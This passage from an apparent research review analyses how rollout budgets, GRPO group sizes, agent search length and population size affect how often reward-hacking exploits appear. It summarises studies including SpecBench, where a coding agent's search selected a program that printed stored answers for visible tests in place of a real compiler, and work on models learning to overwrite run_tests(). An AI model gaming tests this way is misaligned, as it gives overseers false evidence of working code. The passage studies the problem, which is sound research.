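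The total number of rollouts mattered. When switching was so rare that no run learned it on the normal budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it on four or eight times that budget, almost exactly as predicted from the number of rollouts. On the normal budget, training kept rewarding the familiar tool, and the probability of switching fell by a quarter to a half. An exploit could become less likely in the same way if a small run rewarded ordinary solutions many times before it sampled the exploit.

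Group size mattered as well. With 102,400 rollouts in total, 9 of 10 runs learned to switch with groups of 4, and 9 of 10 with groups of 16, but only 1 of 10 did with groups of 256. The rarity of changed locks helps explain this. A run with groups of 256 covers only 400 problems, and the lock has changed in about 20 of them, so the run can expect at most about 20 successful groups, however many rollouts succeed within each one. A run with groups of 4 covers 25,600 problems, about 1,280 of them with a changed lock.

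Splitting the budget into separate runs also made success less likely. With one, two, four and eight starts from the original model, at least one run learned to switch in 9, 7, 5 and 3 of 10 trials, respectively. Each restart loses what the model learned from earlier successes.

### The same number of rollouts in different groups

These results agree with SimHack. Deng and colleagues kept 16 prompts per step and generated more rollouts for each, so the number of groups stayed the same while each group became more likely to contain a hack. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total number of rollouts the same, so they had fewer groups when the groups were larger.

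Whether the division matters for an exploit depends on how many prompts allow it. The table applies their count to 102,400 rollouts in two invented cases. In the first, every prompt allows the exploit, and one rollout in 2,000 contains it. In the second, one prompt in 20 allows it, and one rollout in 100 on those prompts contains it. The expected number of exploits is 51 in both cases.

| Group size | Number of groups | Successful groups, exploit possible on every prompt | Successful groups, exploit possible on one prompt in 20 |
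|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 51 | 50 |
| 16 | 6,400 | 51 | 48 |
| 64 | 1,600 | 50 | 38 |
| 256 | 400 | 48 | 18 |

If the exploit is rare on every prompt, two copies almost never appear in the same group, so only the total number of rollouts matters. If a few prompts account for most of the copies, large groups contain several copies, and the model learns little from the extra ones. The overwrite loophole is closer to the first case, because a model could write its own `run_tests()` for any problem.

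Group size also changes how strongly training reinforces a lone exploit. When GRPO divides by the standard deviation, one success among G rollouts has an advantage of √(G − 1), as Pu and colleagues note, or 3.9 in a group of 16 and 7.9 in a group of 64. SimHack's larger groups may therefore have made hacking appear earlier partly by reinforcing each early hack more strongly. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues mostly left out the division, so a lone success had an advantage close to 1 in all but the smallest groups.

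A simple addition to SimHack would separate these effects by comparing 16 prompts with 64 rollouts each to 64 prompts with 16 rollouts each. Both setups use 1,024 rollouts per step, so they would sample an exploit that is rare on every prompt nearly equally often. A difference in onset would then have to come from how training uses each prompt's group of rollouts.

### Longer searches by coding agents

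A coding agent can also produce more candidates by working for longer. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests of each feature by itself, but not the tests that combined the same features as real users would. The reward hacking gap is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

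SpecBench compares three ways of searching. AIDE, which three of the four SpecBench authors helped create, keeps a tree of programs and extends the most promising one. Linear repeatedly revises a single program and returns the last version. Autoresearch also revises a single program, but keeps the version with the best visible score.

Longer searches didn't close the gap. The typical gap grew late in the search with AIDE and Linear, and stayed flatter with Autoresearch. The largest gaps persisted throughout and often widened. But no strategy was consistently safer. Of the agents tested, Codex had its largest gap with Autoresearch, while OpenCode had its largest with AIDE.

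One run shows how a longer search can replace a real solution with an exploit. Codex had to write a compiler for the C programming language. AIDE first found a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later it found a program that recognised the visible test inputs and printed stored answers. That program passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and AIDE selected it. If the search had stopped earlier, it would have returned the real compiler.

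But such deliberate exploits were rare, and most of the gap came from unfinished work. In the database task, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query, which passed the visible tests but failed when a query combined several types. A gap can appear even when nobody is optimising for SpecBench's tests. Zhao and colleagues ran them on a C compiler that Claude had written under human supervision for a different set of tests. It passed 98 percent of the visible tests but only 83 percent of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs that it should have rejected. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero.

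This also explains why the gap shrank with stronger models. All the models passed nearly all the visible tests, but stronger ones built more complete programs and so passed more hidden tests. Ishibashi and colleagues found that more capable agents exploited a circle-packing evaluator more often, but the two results are compatible because the studies measured different things.

The SpecBench paper includes as an appendix an earlier study by the same team, and its figures are easier to compare with the supply formula. Agents tried to speed up small programs that run on graphics processors. The researchers counted an optimisation as reward hacking if it made the small program faster when run alone but didn't speed up the training of a complete model. The share of tasks with reward hacking rose from 26.4 percent after 10 steps to 57.8 percent after 100.

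If each step had the same chance of producing such a result, 26.4 percent after 10 steps would imply 95 percent after 100, but the actual rise was much smaller. Some tasks were probably easier to exploit than others, and successive steps revised the same programs, so 100 steps amounted to far fewer than 100 independent draws. The count may also include real improvements that were too small to matter in a complete model. The longer search did produce more misleading successes, but the study varied the number of steps, not the number of candidates the search held at once.

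### Forecasting rare outputs from a small sample

When a small sample contains no exploits, the rule of three gives only an upper bound on π. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each query by measuring its probability of producing a harmful output, such as instructions for making dangerous chemicals, instead of recording only whether it did. Even if none of a thousand queries produces such an output, one may have a one in a billion chance of doing so and another a one in 100,000 chance.

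Jones and colleagues' method focuses on the riskiest queries. Let Q(n) be the probability threshold that the top 1/n of queries meet or exceed, which is roughly the highest probability expected among n queries. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, suggests that −ln Q(n) often follows a power law in n. They fit this relationship to the ten highest probabilities in a small sample and extrapolate to a larger one.

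For example, suppose that the top 1 percent of queries produce the output at least once in a million attempts, and the top 0.1 percent at least once in 100,000. Then −ln Q falls from 13.8 to 11.5, or to 5/6 of its value, as n rises from 100 to 1,000. Two more tenfold increases, to n = 100,000, each multiply it by 5/6 again, which brings it to 8.0. The riskiest of 100,000 queries should therefore produce the output about once in 3,000 attempts.

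Jones and colleagues used 900 queries to forecast the risk among 90,000. For harmful instructions, 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. In a wider set of tests of the riskiest query, 72 percent were within a factor of ten, and 34 percent were too low. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest, was too low 72 percent of the time.

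Forecasting exploits this way would require three conditions:

- **Someone must be able to measure very small exploit probabilities.** Jones and colleagues usually calculated the probability of one particular sentence, which is cheap. An exploit can take many forms, and a designer may not know any of them. When they accepted any useful answer, they had to draw 100 to 500 samples per query.
- **The large sample must come from the same distribution as the small one.** This may be true of best-of-n, or of the first generation of a search. It stops being true once selection changes the parents in the prompt or training changes the model.
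- **The small sample must already hint at the exploit.** If a loophole exists in only one prompt in 50,000, a sample of 900 will almost certainly miss it, and the other prompts' probabilities say nothing about it.

Even a known exploit's rate can be hard to estimate. EleutherAI's *reward hacking indicators* describes an attempt to estimate how often GPT-OSS-20b, a model with about 20 billion parameters, exploited tests as researchers trained it on examples of exploits. They used importance sampling, which meant starting the model's reasoning with text that led towards an exploit, counting how often it went on to exploit the tests, and correcting for how unlikely it was to write that text unprompted. At the first checkpoint, the estimate was 3 in a billion, while the measured rate was about 3 in 10,000.

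The estimates were too low by a factor of 100 to 100,000 early in training, because they left out the usual way the model found exploits. At one early checkpoint, 62.5 percent of the exploits followed reasoning that contained no word such as "cheat" or "bypass", and the model seemed to have found them by accident. The trend in the estimates predicted which exploits would become common, but the test was easy, since it mostly compared a model that had trained on exploits with models that hadn't.

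### A direct test in a genetic algorithm

We found no experiment that counted exploits while varying a genetic algorithm's population size. The closest experiments measured progress towards an intended solution.

*Evolving winning strategies for Nim-like games* (2021) varied the population size and kept the number of generations at 100. A population of 20 found a winning strategy in 6 of 50 runs, and a population of 140 found one in 37. The larger population also scored seven times as many candidates. If every candidate had the same chance of winning, seven times as many would raise the 6 successes to about 30, so the extra candidates could explain most of the increase. Chance differences between runs were also considerable. In a second experiment, a population of 100 succeeded in 41 runs, although no population in the first had exceeded 37.

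Two studies compared population sizes on a fixed budget, both using lexicase selection, which compares candidates on one test at a time in random order instead of adding up their scores. In *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024), the task was to climb steadily towards an optimum. Populations of 50, 100 and 500 were progressively slower, and one of 5,000 did worst. In *An Exploration of Exploration* (2021), the task had many possible starting points, and only some led to the best result. A population of 1,000 retained more of them than a population of 500 that ran for twice as many generations. Small populations may therefore be better at finding exploits that reward each small step, and large ones at finding exploits at the end of an unpromising path.

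A direct test would plant an exploit of known order in a simple fitness function, such as counting the ones in a bit string. It would vary the population size, first with the number of generations fixed and then with the number of evaluations fixed. It would also vary the exploit's payoff and whether partial matches raise fitness. For each run, it would record when the exploit first appears, whether it takes over the population, and whether the run returns it.

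Suppose the exploit needs 17 particular bits, those bits add no fitness until all are correct, and every candidate has the same chance of containing the exploit. If each run has 100,000 evaluations, the supply formula predicts that 53 percent of runs will find the exploit, whether the population is 100, 1,000 or 10,000. If each run instead has 100 generations, the formula predicts 7 percent for a population of 100, 53 percent for 1,000 and over 99 percent for 10,000. Two hundred runs at each setting would measure a rate near one half to within about seven percentage points. If the large populations found the exploit less often than predicted, the shortfall would measure how many of their candidates were near-copies that added nothing to the search.
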